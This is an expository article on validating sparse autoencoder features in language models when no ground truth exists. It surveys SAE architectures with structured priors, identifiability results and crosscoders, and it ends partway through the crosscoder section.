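# Validating sparse autoencoder features in language models without ground truth

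## Sparse autoencoders and the missing ground truth

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active units. Researchers train SAEs hoping that each unit will represent something recognisable in the text, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts. Training an SAE requires no labelled examples, so it can reveal things nobody thought to look for. But researchers have no list of what a language model really represents (the ground truth) to check the results against, so every claim that an SAE has found something real rests on indirect evidence.

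### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers called the token's activation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses Pythia-160M, a small open model whose activations have 768 numbers each.

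Single numbers in such vectors are poor units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for such mixtures is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the model supposedly represents, and in superposition the model stores more features than its activations have dimensions. Each feature gets a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

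A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, and the interference stays low only while few features are active together. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) links the idea to compressed sensing, the mathematics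 of recovering a long vector of mostly zeros from a short one.

Whether large language models work this way remains open. Superposition in them is still a hypothesis and not an established fact, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). SAEs take it for granted, in the form

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where x is the activation, each fⱼ is the direction of one feature, m is much larger than the number of dimensions, and almost all of the strengths aⱼ are zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, illustrate the formula with the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

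The formula assumes that features add up linearly and that few are active at once. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested both assumptions together on several small language models and found that sparse sums fitted the activations much better than they fitted control data. This makes the formula a reasonable approximation, but it doesn't show whether the vectors in a well-fitting sum are the ones the model uses.

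### How an SAE works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, a list of non-negative numbers, one for each unit or "latent". The decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Each column of D belongs to one latent. This is the latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. There are usually many more latents than dimensions; Nelson and colleagues used 4,096 for their 768. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over millions or billions of tokens:

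loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes the code towards few active latents. The decoder directions must have a fixed length, normally 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions long and the strengths small.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each activation has two numbers and an SAE has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0) for "country", (0, 1) for "starts with C" and (−0.6, −0.8) for "verb". The activation for "Canada" is (3, 2). The encoder measures how far the activation points along each direction and gets 3, 2 and −3.4; ReLU turns the last into 0. The decoder adds 3 × (1, 0) and 2 × (0, 1), which reconstructs (3, 2) exactly from two active latents. With λ = 0.1, the loss is the reconstruction error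 of 0 plus a sparsity penalty of 0.1 × 5, or 0.5. An encoder that outputs both strengths 0.05 too low gets a slightly lower loss of 0.495, because the error rises to only 0.005 while the penalty falls to 0.49.

This pull towards zero, known as shrinkage, is one reason later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) proposed the TopK SAE, which keeps the k strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, k per token on average, so some tokens can use more than others. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which leaves a latent's value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

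Three quantities describe the outcome of training. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation, so an SAE that always returned the average would score 0 and one that reconstructed every activation perfectly would score 1. Dead latents never, or almost never, activate. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. They found up to 90% of latents dead without countermeasures, and 7% dead in their largest SAE when they used them.

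The method took this form between 2022 and 2024. Following the toy models of superposition, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on small language models and obtained latents that were easier to describe than neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) independently reported the same finding. Gao and colleagues then scaled the method up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. The lack of ground truth was apparent from the start. Cunningham and colleagues wrote of unknown "ground truth network features", and Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for judging whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory.

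### Two dictionaries for the same data

Reconstruction error does not work as that number because different dictionaries, or sets of decoder directions, can rebuild the same activations equally well. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each along its own axis, so that a blue square is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), with the first 1 for blue and the second for square. The data consist of nine such objects. One SAE has a latent for each colour and each shape. Another has a latent for each combination, with a unit-length decoder direction halfway between the colour's axis and the shape's.

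| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| What a latent stands for | one colour or one shape | one coloured shape |
| Active latents per object (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Strength of each active latent | 1 | 1.41 |
| L1 penalty per object | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |

Both reconstructions are perfect. By construction the network keeps colour and shape apart, yet the loss is lower for the dictionary that fuses them.

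The trick does not require the extra width. Suppose an ordinary dog has the activation (1, 0) and a labrador has (1, 1). A dictionary with directions for "dog", (1, 0), and "labrador", (0, 1), reconstructs both, but the labrador needs two active latents. If the second direction points along (1, 1) instead, the labrador needs only one. The SAE still has two latents and no error, but its "dog" latent is now inactive on labradors, which is called feature absorption. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved more generally that in a dictionary optimal for the L1 loss, no latent is active only when some other latent is active, unless their directions coincide. The proof assumes an idealised SAE whose encoder finds the best possible code, but Dorrell also found no violation among some 14 million pairs of latents in a real SAE for GPT-2 small, on the kind of text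 used in training. The lack of a "dog" latent above the "labrador" latent in an SAE is therefore weak evidence about whether the network has such a hierarchy, which is one reason to build relations between latents into the training.

Widening the SAE makes the problem worse. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, giving every data point its own latent is an optimal solution. Similarly, Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide TopK SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly yet have no structure.

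A better dictionary can even have worse reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and restricted an SAE to an average of five active latents. The trained SAE blended features that tended to occur together and reached a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE built by hand from the true features, under the same restriction, had an error of 4.88. Training under that restriction therefore leads away from the correct features, and a researcher who ranked the two SAEs by reconstruction would reject the correct one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that the problem is not limited to a badly chosen L0, since most of their SAEs missed most of the planted features despite a matching L0.

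### What theory guarantees

The problem of missing ground truth is older than SAEs. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that try to recover the separate factors behind a set of data without labels, such as the shape and position of an object in an image. They proved that any two or more independent factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every scrambled factor depends on every original one, while the observed data keep exactly the same distribution. A method that uses only the data therefore cannot tell the original factors from the scrambled ones. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

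The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, and the paper that proved it notes that recovery may still be possible when the data have structure and the method assumes the right one. SAEs assume that activations are linear sums with few active terms. The theorem therefore leaves room for SAEs to succeed, but their success depends on this assumption being true of the language model, and the activations alone cannot fully confirm it.

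Under strict conditions, the sparsity assumption is enough to identify the original dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved this in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* for data that are exact sums of at most k dictionary directions, provided that no two different codes with k or fewer active entries give the same vector. Given enough samples, any method that reproduces such data exactly with equally sparse codes has found the original dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries. One version of the proof requires k + 1 samples from every possible set of k features. For the SAEs of Nelson and colleagues, with 4,096 latents and 40 active, there are more than 10⁹⁶ such sets. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. The requirement of exact reconstruction is a more serious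 obstacle, because SAEs on real activations always leave an error.

Results closer to SAEs are also conditional. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs recover the true features when those features are extremely sparse, and describes how recovery becomes partial when they are not. Nelson and colleagues add that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not determine the codes uniquely. For example, if a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1.6, 0.8) can be written as the first plus the third, or as 1.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Both codes use two active latents and reconstruct the activation exactly, but they imply that different features are present in the input.

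Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which two separately trained SAEs must nearly agree in both dictionary and codes. Reconstruction error must be low, latents that occur together must point in sufficiently different directions, and the data must contain a rich enough variety of combinations of latents. The theorem shows agreement between runs, but they note that agreement with the true features can't be evaluated without access to those features.

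### Five claims about a latent

When someone says that an SAE has found a "real" feature, the word can carry any of five claims:

- The latent returns when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.
- It matches a category that people already have.
- It stands in a hierarchy with other latents, as "dog" stands above "labrador".
- The model uses it, in the sense that changing the latent changes the model's later computation in a fitting way.
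- It is the model's own unit of representation, and not merely a convenient way of summarising the activations.

People can easily mistake evidence of one of these for evidence of the others. Bricken and colleagues studied in detail a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. An SAE for a second language model, trained from another random start, contained a latent whose activity correlated with it at 0.91. Removing the original latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. These results are good evidence that the latent picks out a category and that the model uses it, and some evidence that it recurs across models. But the same SAE had other latents for Arabic script, and one of them fired on the prefix "al-" exactly where the main latent was inactive. We can't tell from these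 measurements whether the model has one unit for Arabic script, several, or none that lines up with these latents. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are a description imposed afterwards.

In the coloured-shapes example, suppose that the network's later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with nine latents would still have one for "blue square". That latent could well appear in every training run, because the sparsity penalty favours it each time. It would match a category that anyone would recognise. Suppressing it would change what the network does with blue squares, because its direction contains both blue and square. All three observations would hold even though "blue square" is not a unit of the network.

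One problem with that last claim is that nobody has settled what it means. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They preferred the third but did not commit to it. Leask and colleagues set a stricter standard, a set of units that is unique, complete and indivisible, and they report that SAEs do not meet it. When they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, a latent for "Einstein" split into latents such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

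Nelson and colleagues argue that if two runs on the same model yield incompatible dictionaries, the dictionaries cannot both be the model's true mechanism. Poor agreement between runs therefore counts against any claim to have found the ground truth. It counts less against a single latent, which the second run may have missed. Good agreement supports a claim to ground truth less strongly than poor agreement undermines it, because both runs have the same objective and can produce the same errors.

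## Training sparse autoencoders with structured priors

Two training runs can share an error because they share an objective, so one remedy is to change the objective. Several research groups have done this by building a structured prior, an assumption about how latents relate to one another, into the architecture or the loss. One prior arranges latents in a tree, and another puts broad latents before narrow ones. A prior that fits the language model can steer training away from errors such as feature absorption, but it complicates validation because a property built into the method is not evidence about the model. For example, an architecture that forces latents into a tree produces an SAE that contains a tree whether or not the language model does.

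### What ordinary SAEs assume

Even an SAE without a structured prior makes assumptions about the data. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) derives these from the region of activation space in which a latent is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's components exceeds a threshold, so its region lies on one side of a flat boundary. It can pick out a concept cleanly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent is active when it is among the k strongest, so its region depends on the other latents and consists of pyramids that fan out from the origin. It can pick out concepts that differ in angle, but the fixed k gives every token the same number of active latents, which suits the data only if all concepts fill the same number of dimensions.

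To see what happens when these assumptions fail, Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial clusters of points, each representing one concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on every point of a cluster and on no others. In the first experiment, some clusters in a two-dimensional space lay so close to the origin that no straight line could separate them from the rest. Some latents in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster, but none exceeded 0.5 for an inner one. In the second experiment, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

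They then designed an SAE called SpaDE for exactly these two difficulties. Its encoder stores a point wᵢ for each latent and measures how far the activation is from it:

z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Sparsemax returns the list of non-negative numbers summing to 1 that is closest to its input, usually with many zeros. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster, though it also split one cluster in two. It makes its own assumption that distance separates concepts, and it treats concepts as points instead of directions. As *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes, this means that mixtures stay inside the bounded shape that the points span, whereas sums of directions can extend without limit.

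According to the Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, plots of reconstruction against sparsity, the usual way to compare SAEs, do not show which concepts an SAE misses. The evidence comes from artificial clusters, a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and an image model. It shows that a wrong assumption about the data can hide a concept from an SAE, but it does not show which assumptions suit a large language model.

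### Nested prefixes and graded penalties

The first structured priors for language models were a response to feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty even in a hierarchy of one parent and one child feature.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, removed much of this incentive. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and reconstructs each activation several times, using a longer stretch of the list each time:

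loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α × (auxiliary loss)

x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only, and the auxiliary loss keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. The largest experiment used 65,536 latents and five prefixes, with lengths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions and are the only ones used in the first, while the last 34,816 contribute only to the fifth.

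In the dog example from the previous section, an ordinary dog has the activations (1, 0) and a labrador has (1, 1). We assume that the first prefix contains only the "dog" latent. If the "labrador" latent has absorbed the labradors, this prefix reconstructs a labrador as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If the "dog" latent stays active on labradors, as in the hierarchy, the prefix reconstructs it as (1, 0), with an error of 1. The full dictionary reconstructs the labrador perfectly in both cases, so the nested reconstruction error is now lower for the hierarchy.

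But the nested loss has its own bias. If half of the dogs are labradors, the best direction for a prefix with a single latent is roughly (0.85, 0.53) rather than (1, 0), which reduces the prefix's average error from 0.5 to 0.19. Matryoshka training can therefore shift a parent's direction towards its most common children.

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B, an open Google model, using 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance and a BatchTopK SAE explained 72%. The absorption rate, measured on latents for a word's first letter, was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. Computing five reconstructions made training about 50% slower. They also examined a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words in general. In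 an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a "Lily" latent and a latent for female words that still responded to "Lily".

These results are good evidence that the method reduces absorption, but weaker evidence that the language model is organised from general to specific. A prefix of 2,048 latents that has to reconstruct everything will tend to contain broad latents even on data without a hierarchy. A Matryoshka SAE also doesn't record which latent is the parent of which, so researchers have to infer the links afterwards. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss does not guarantee the same useful latents in every training run.

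A cheaper way to treat latents unequally is to vary the sparsity penalty. Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, divide the latents into five groups and halve the penalty at each step:

λₖ = λ_base × 0.5ᵏ

The penalty on a latent in the last group is thus a sixteenth of the penalty on an equally strong latent in the first group. This exponentially weighted group SAE (EWG-SAE) needs no extra reconstructions, so the added compute should be negligible. Li and Ren report less absorption, for example of "starts with S" into "short", with reconstruction as good as that of leading SAEs. They also found negative correlations between the groups, which they took as confirmation of a hierarchy. That interpretation is doubtful because groups with different penalties will differ in their activity whatever the data look like. If the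 correlations concern activity, a hierarchy would also predict the opposite sign for parents and children, since "dog" should be active whenever "labrador" is.

### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, left the loss largely alone and changed the way the encoder chooses latents. An ordinary encoder computes all strengths at once. Their Matching Pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) starts with the whole activation as its residual, the part still to explain, and repeats three steps:

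1. Take the inner product of the residual with every decoder direction.
2. Choose the latent with the largest inner product, which becomes its strength.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.

If a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.5, 1.5), the inner products are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.1. The encoder selects the third latent, which leaves the residual (0.24, −0.18). The inner products with this residual are 0.24, −0.18 and 0, so the encoder selects the first latent, and the residual becomes (0, −0.18). The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step and never revises an earlier one. Two latents therefore leave a small error here, although 1.5 times the first direction plus 1.5 times the second would have been exact.

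It follows from the algebra that the reconstruction error never rises when the encoder takes another step, and that the residual after each step is orthogonal to the direction just chosen. The residual may not be orthogonal to directions chosen earlier. In the example, the final residual is orthogonal to the first direction but not to the third. Costa and colleagues observed that residuals in trained MP-SAEs were often nearly orthogonal to all earlier choices, which the design encourages but does not guarantee. The plain form of the encoder needs more computation than an ordinary encoder because it compares the residual with the whole dictionary at every step. For 40 active latents, it makes about 40 passes instead of one.

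The MP-SAE suits a hierarchy in which parent and child directions are at right angles but siblings may overlap, a geometry that earlier work had reported in language models. Costa and colleagues built artificial data with this geometry, using 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels separate but pushed sibling directions too far apart. Only the MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the overlap among siblings, provided the overlap was not too large. Because the data matched the prior, the experiment shows that the MP-SAE can find this structure, but not how common the structure is.

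Most of their tests on real activations used image models and image-text models, where MP-SAEs reconstructed more variance with the same number of latents. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on a language model, GPT-2 small. The MP-SAE had the best reconstruction, but it did worse than a plain TopK SAE on absorption and on splitting, in which several narrow latents replace one general latent. Its latents were also harder to interpret. Good reconstruction and success on artificial data that matched the prior were poor predictors of how it would perform on these other measures.

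### Explicit trees

Researchers using nested prefixes or sequential selection must work out for themselves which features are parents of which. Other designs, including the similarly named H-SAE and HSAE, store these links.

The H-SAE comes from Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Its premise is that the representation of "corgi" is the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, and that the second kind of vector lies in a small subspace belonging to "dog". Each top-level latent therefore has a miniature SAE attached to it. An activation x passes through the following steps:

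1. A TopK encoder computes the top-level code and keeps the 32 strongest latents.
2. For each active latent j, a matrix Pⱼ maps x into that latent's own subspace, which has 4 dimensions if the latent has 16 sublatents and 8 if it has more.
3. The miniature SAE computes the strengths of the sublatents and keeps only the strongest.
4. A second matrix, Uⱼ, maps the result back to the full activation space.
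5. The decoder adds everything up:

x̂ = Σⱼ ( zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Pⱼx) )

The sum runs over the active top-level latents, and dⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. The loss includes the error of x̂ plus a tenth of the error from using the top level alone. This second term encourages top-level latents to be meaningful themselves and not just switch on their sublatents. Two smaller terms penalise large strengths and overlap between top-level latents. The overlap penalty was good at preventing dead latents, but Muchane and colleagues were unsure whether it also made latents combine more cleanly, as originally intended.

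The additional layer adds little computation because the SAE runs only the parts that belong to active latents. The top-level encoder, with its 16,384 latents, performs 16,384 multiplications for each number in the activation. Mapping into and out of 32 four-dimensional subspaces adds 2 × 32 × 4 = 256 multiplications, less than 2% of the encoder's total.

Muchane and colleagues trained their SAEs for four epochs on 1 billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. H-SAEs explained more variance than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. With 64 sublatents per latent, an H-SAE matched a standard SAE that needed four times the compute. However, the H-SAE activates one sublatent for each of its 32 active latents, so it can describe a token with 64 active units, while the baseline has 32. The extra units alone would improve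 reconstruction somewhat.

In one example, a top-level latent for marriage had sublatents for marriage, engagement and divorce. These are related by topic, but divorce is not a kind of marriage. The architecture guarantees that a sublatent is active only when its parent is, and that at most one sublatent of each parent is active at a time, but not that a sublatent's concept is a special case of its parent's.

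The H-SAE's strongest latents also changed less across translations than the standard SAE's, a result that owes less to the design. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. On a scale from 0 (identical sets) to 16 (nothing in common), English and French differed by 8.4 in the H-SAE and 9.8 in the standard SAE. The H-SAE also had the smaller difference for the other five language pairs. Since the loss contains nothing about languages, this is some evidence that the top-level latents are more general.

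The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues allows more than two levels. Every latent above the lowest layer of the dictionary has an assigned parent in an earlier layer or hangs directly from an imaginary root. A gate enforces the link:

fᵢ*(x) = fᵢ(x) if the parent's gated strength is above 0, and 0 otherwise

Here fᵢ(x) is the strength that latent i would have without the gate. The loss resembles the Matryoshka loss. For each layer l, it adds the error of the reconstruction from layers 1 to l:

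loss = Σₗ ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂ₗ)‖² + auxiliary losses

In a rigid tree, a child whose parent is never active can never become active and learns nothing. Cao and colleagues therefore move dead children to new parents at regular intervals. For each possible parent, they add up the loss on the inputs where it is active. This total is the parent's capacity. They then assign children one by one to the parent with the largest capacity per child, counting the new one. If two parents have capacities of 12 and 5 and there are three children to place, the first parent gets the first two children (12 against 5, then 6 against 5) and the second parent gets the third (5 against 4). Only children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens move.

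This rule places latents where there is error left to reduce, regardless of their meaning. A link in the tree may therefore have no meaning at first, and whether it acquires one depends on later training. On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, the Tree SAE reconstructed activations better than TopK and Matryoshka SAEs and roughly equalled the Matryoshka SAE on absorption. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it still had many more dead latents than the other designs, despite the reallocation. They also warn that a child latent that activates only when its parent does may still be unrelated to it in meaning, and the gate cannot rule this out.

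Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, made the links soft. Their HSAE consists of four SAEs, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, trained together on 100 million activations from layer 13 of Gemma 2-2B. Latents in each SAE can have parents in the next smaller one. If f stands for a latent's contribution to the reconstruction, meaning its strength times its decoder direction, the loss includes this structural term for every parent p:

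‖fₚ(x) − Σ f_c(x)‖², where the sum runs over the children c of p

The term has a weight of 0.01 and is zero when a parent's contribution equals the sum of its children's. A second mechanism randomly replaces some parents with the sum of their children when computing the ordinary reconstruction error, so that the two become interchangeable. Luo and colleagues give a perturbation rate of 5%, but their printed formula would replace parents 95% of the time, which is presumably an error. Every 5,000 steps, training reassigns each latent to the parent in the smaller SAE with the most similar encoder vector, except for the least similar 20%, which have no parent.

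The four SAEs have 30,720 latents in total, so training them takes nearly twice as much compute as training the largest alone. The largest level explained 71.0% of the variance, only slightly less than the 71.2% explained by a separately trained SAE of the same size. On an absorption score where higher is better, the HSAE scored 0.92 and the separate SAE 0.84.

Luo and colleagues also compared the HSAE with a forest assembled afterwards from independently trained SAEs. They predicted that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was, and counted mismatches. The mismatch was 21.3 for the full HSAE and 29.7 without the structural term. The random replacement contributed only 0.9 of the improvement. But the structural term directly penalises differences between a parent and its children, so the lower mismatch confirms that the optimisation worked. The mismatch should fall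 even if the language model had no such hierarchy.

In a somewhat more informative test, a language model judged from examples for both latents whether one concept was a special case of the other. It accepted more pairs from the HSAE than from the assembled forest. This test is still not fully independent of the prior, because training that makes two latents active on the same text also makes their examples look related.

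Luo and colleagues regard the splitting of broad latents in wider SAEs as direct evidence that the language model has a hierarchy. But for the coloured shapes in the previous section, the sparsity penalty alone was enough to favour narrower latents, which is a reason for caution about this interpretation.

### Gaussian priors

A different line of work expresses the prior as a probability distribution over the whole code. It builds on the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a distribution for each latent instead of a single value. The loss includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution q is from a prior distribution p that the researcher chooses:

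loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + β × KL(q ‖ p)

In the variational SAE of Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder computes a mean μᵢ for each latent and adds random noise with a variance of 1. The prior is a standard normal distribution, in which all latents are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. The KL term then reduces to

½ Σᵢ μᵢ²

which is a penalty on the square of every latent's mean. If the prior is instead a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the term becomes ½ μᵀΣ⁻¹μ plus a constant, and relations between latents enter the loss. Consider two latents whose means can be 0 or 1. Under the standard normal prior, it costs 0.5 to switch one of them on and 1 to switch on both. With a prior correlation of 0.8, it costs 1.39 to switch on one and 0.56 to switch on both, leaving the constant aside. The correlated prior makes joint activity cheaper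 than activity alone. Latents that turn out to be active together under such a prior may simply be following it.

In early experiments on synthetic data, a prior with a correlation of 0.8 seemed to recover planted features more cleanly than one with independent latents. On data where three features were correlated at 0.8, a variational model had a reconstruction error of 0.018, compared with 0.025 for an SAE with an L1 penalty. However, the variational model had 14 of its 32 latents active and the SAE had only 10, and additional active latents tend to reduce the error by themselves. A low error is also weak evidence that a method has found the planted directions.

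Baker and Li got a negative result on real activations when they trained variational SAEs on layer 0 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The KL term did not make the code sparse, so they combined it with TopK. Compared with an ordinary TopK SAE, the variational one did more damage to the language model's predictions and explained slightly less variance at most settings. It also reportedly had 82% fewer live latents (1,227 against 6,970). The exact figure is uncertain because 6,970 exceeds the stated dictionary size of 2,048, but their plots clearly show that many latents died.

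Baker and Li attribute the variational SAE's smaller number of live latents to the KL term. Only the k selected latents contribute to the reconstruction and can reduce its error, but the KL penalty applies to all latents. A latent that drops out of the top k therefore keeps shrinking towards zero, with little to make it grow again. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the KL term's effect, because the variational SAE also differed from the baseline in its added noise. The variational SAE did better on two tests of whether one can remove a concept without disturbing others. Baker and Li attribute these better results to the smaller number of live latents and conclude that variational methods are not a promising direction for SAEs.

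That conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. The experiment used a standard normal prior, which has no structure because it treats the latents as independent. This prior is also an odd choice for a sparse code, because a normally distributed variable is almost never exactly zero. The experiment did not test correlated priors or penalties based on a graph of related latents. These may still have the same problem, because any normal prior centred on zero pulls unselected latents towards zero.

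### What cannot count as a finding

A reported property of an SAE is evidence about the language model only if it would be different had the same SAE been trained on random numbers. In a gated tree, children are active only when their parents are, whatever the training data. The activation coverage of the tree's links, meaning the share of a child's activations on which the parent is also active, would therefore be 1 in both cases.

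Soft priors need more care, because training can fail to satisfy them. If a prior fits the data poorly, the structural term in the loss stays high or reconstruction gets worse. A prior that training satisfies with almost no loss in reconstruction has therefore passed a test, but a weak one, because many dictionaries reconstruct equally well. A stronger test would be to train a second SAE with a deliberately wrong prior, such as a tree in which each feature's parent is assigned at random and then fixed. If that SAE reconstructed the activations just as well, there would be no particular reason to think the original tree was the model's own.

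The table's middle column lists what each design enforces or directly encourages. The last column gives examples of claims that the design leaves open, so a test could support or refute them.

| Design | Built in, so not a finding | Not built in, so open to testing |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | At most k latents are active on every token | Whether the latents match concepts |
| Matryoshka SAE | Early latents reconstruct activations without later ones, and tend to be broad | Whether particular early and late latents are parent and child |
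| EWG-SAE | Groups of latents differ in how strongly the loss penalises them, and hence in activity | Whether the groups correspond to levels of generality |
| MP-SAE | Each residual is at right angles to the last chosen direction; more steps never increase the error | Whether parent and child directions are at right angles in the language model |
| H-SAE | A sublatent is active only with its parent, and never together with a sibling | Whether sublatents are special cases of the parent |
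| Tree SAE | A child is active only with its parent | Whether parent and child are related in meaning |
| HSAE | Each latent has at most one parent; a parent's contribution is pushed towards the sum of its children's | Whether people or other models would recognise the same hierarchy |
| Variational SAE, standard normal prior | Means are pushed towards zero | Whether the surviving latents are more useful |
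| Variational SAE, correlated prior | Latents with a positive prior correlation are pushed to be active together | Whether such latents belong together in the language model |

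## Training crosscoders with structured priors

An SAE describes one layer of one model. Language models often carry the same information through many layers, so SAEs trained on different layers each learn their own latent for it, and researchers must then work out which latents match. A crosscoder uses one set of latents for several layers or several models. This sharing is a structured prior because it assumes that a feature is active on the same tokens wherever it occurs. Researchers have mostly used crosscoders to compare two models, and some of the differences they found were artifacts of the training loss.

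### One code for several layers

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Anthropic, proposed the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. For layers 1 to n, it computes:

z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + … + Eₙxₙ + c)

x̂ₗ = Dₗz + bₗ

loss = Σₗ ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖d₁ᵢ‖ + … + ‖dₙᵢ‖)

Here xₗ is the activation at layer l, and dₗᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i at that layer. All layers share one code z, but each has its own decoder. Unlike in an SAE, decoder directions can have any length, because the penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the sum of its decoder directions' lengths across layers. A latent whose decoder direction has length zero at some layer contributes nothing there.

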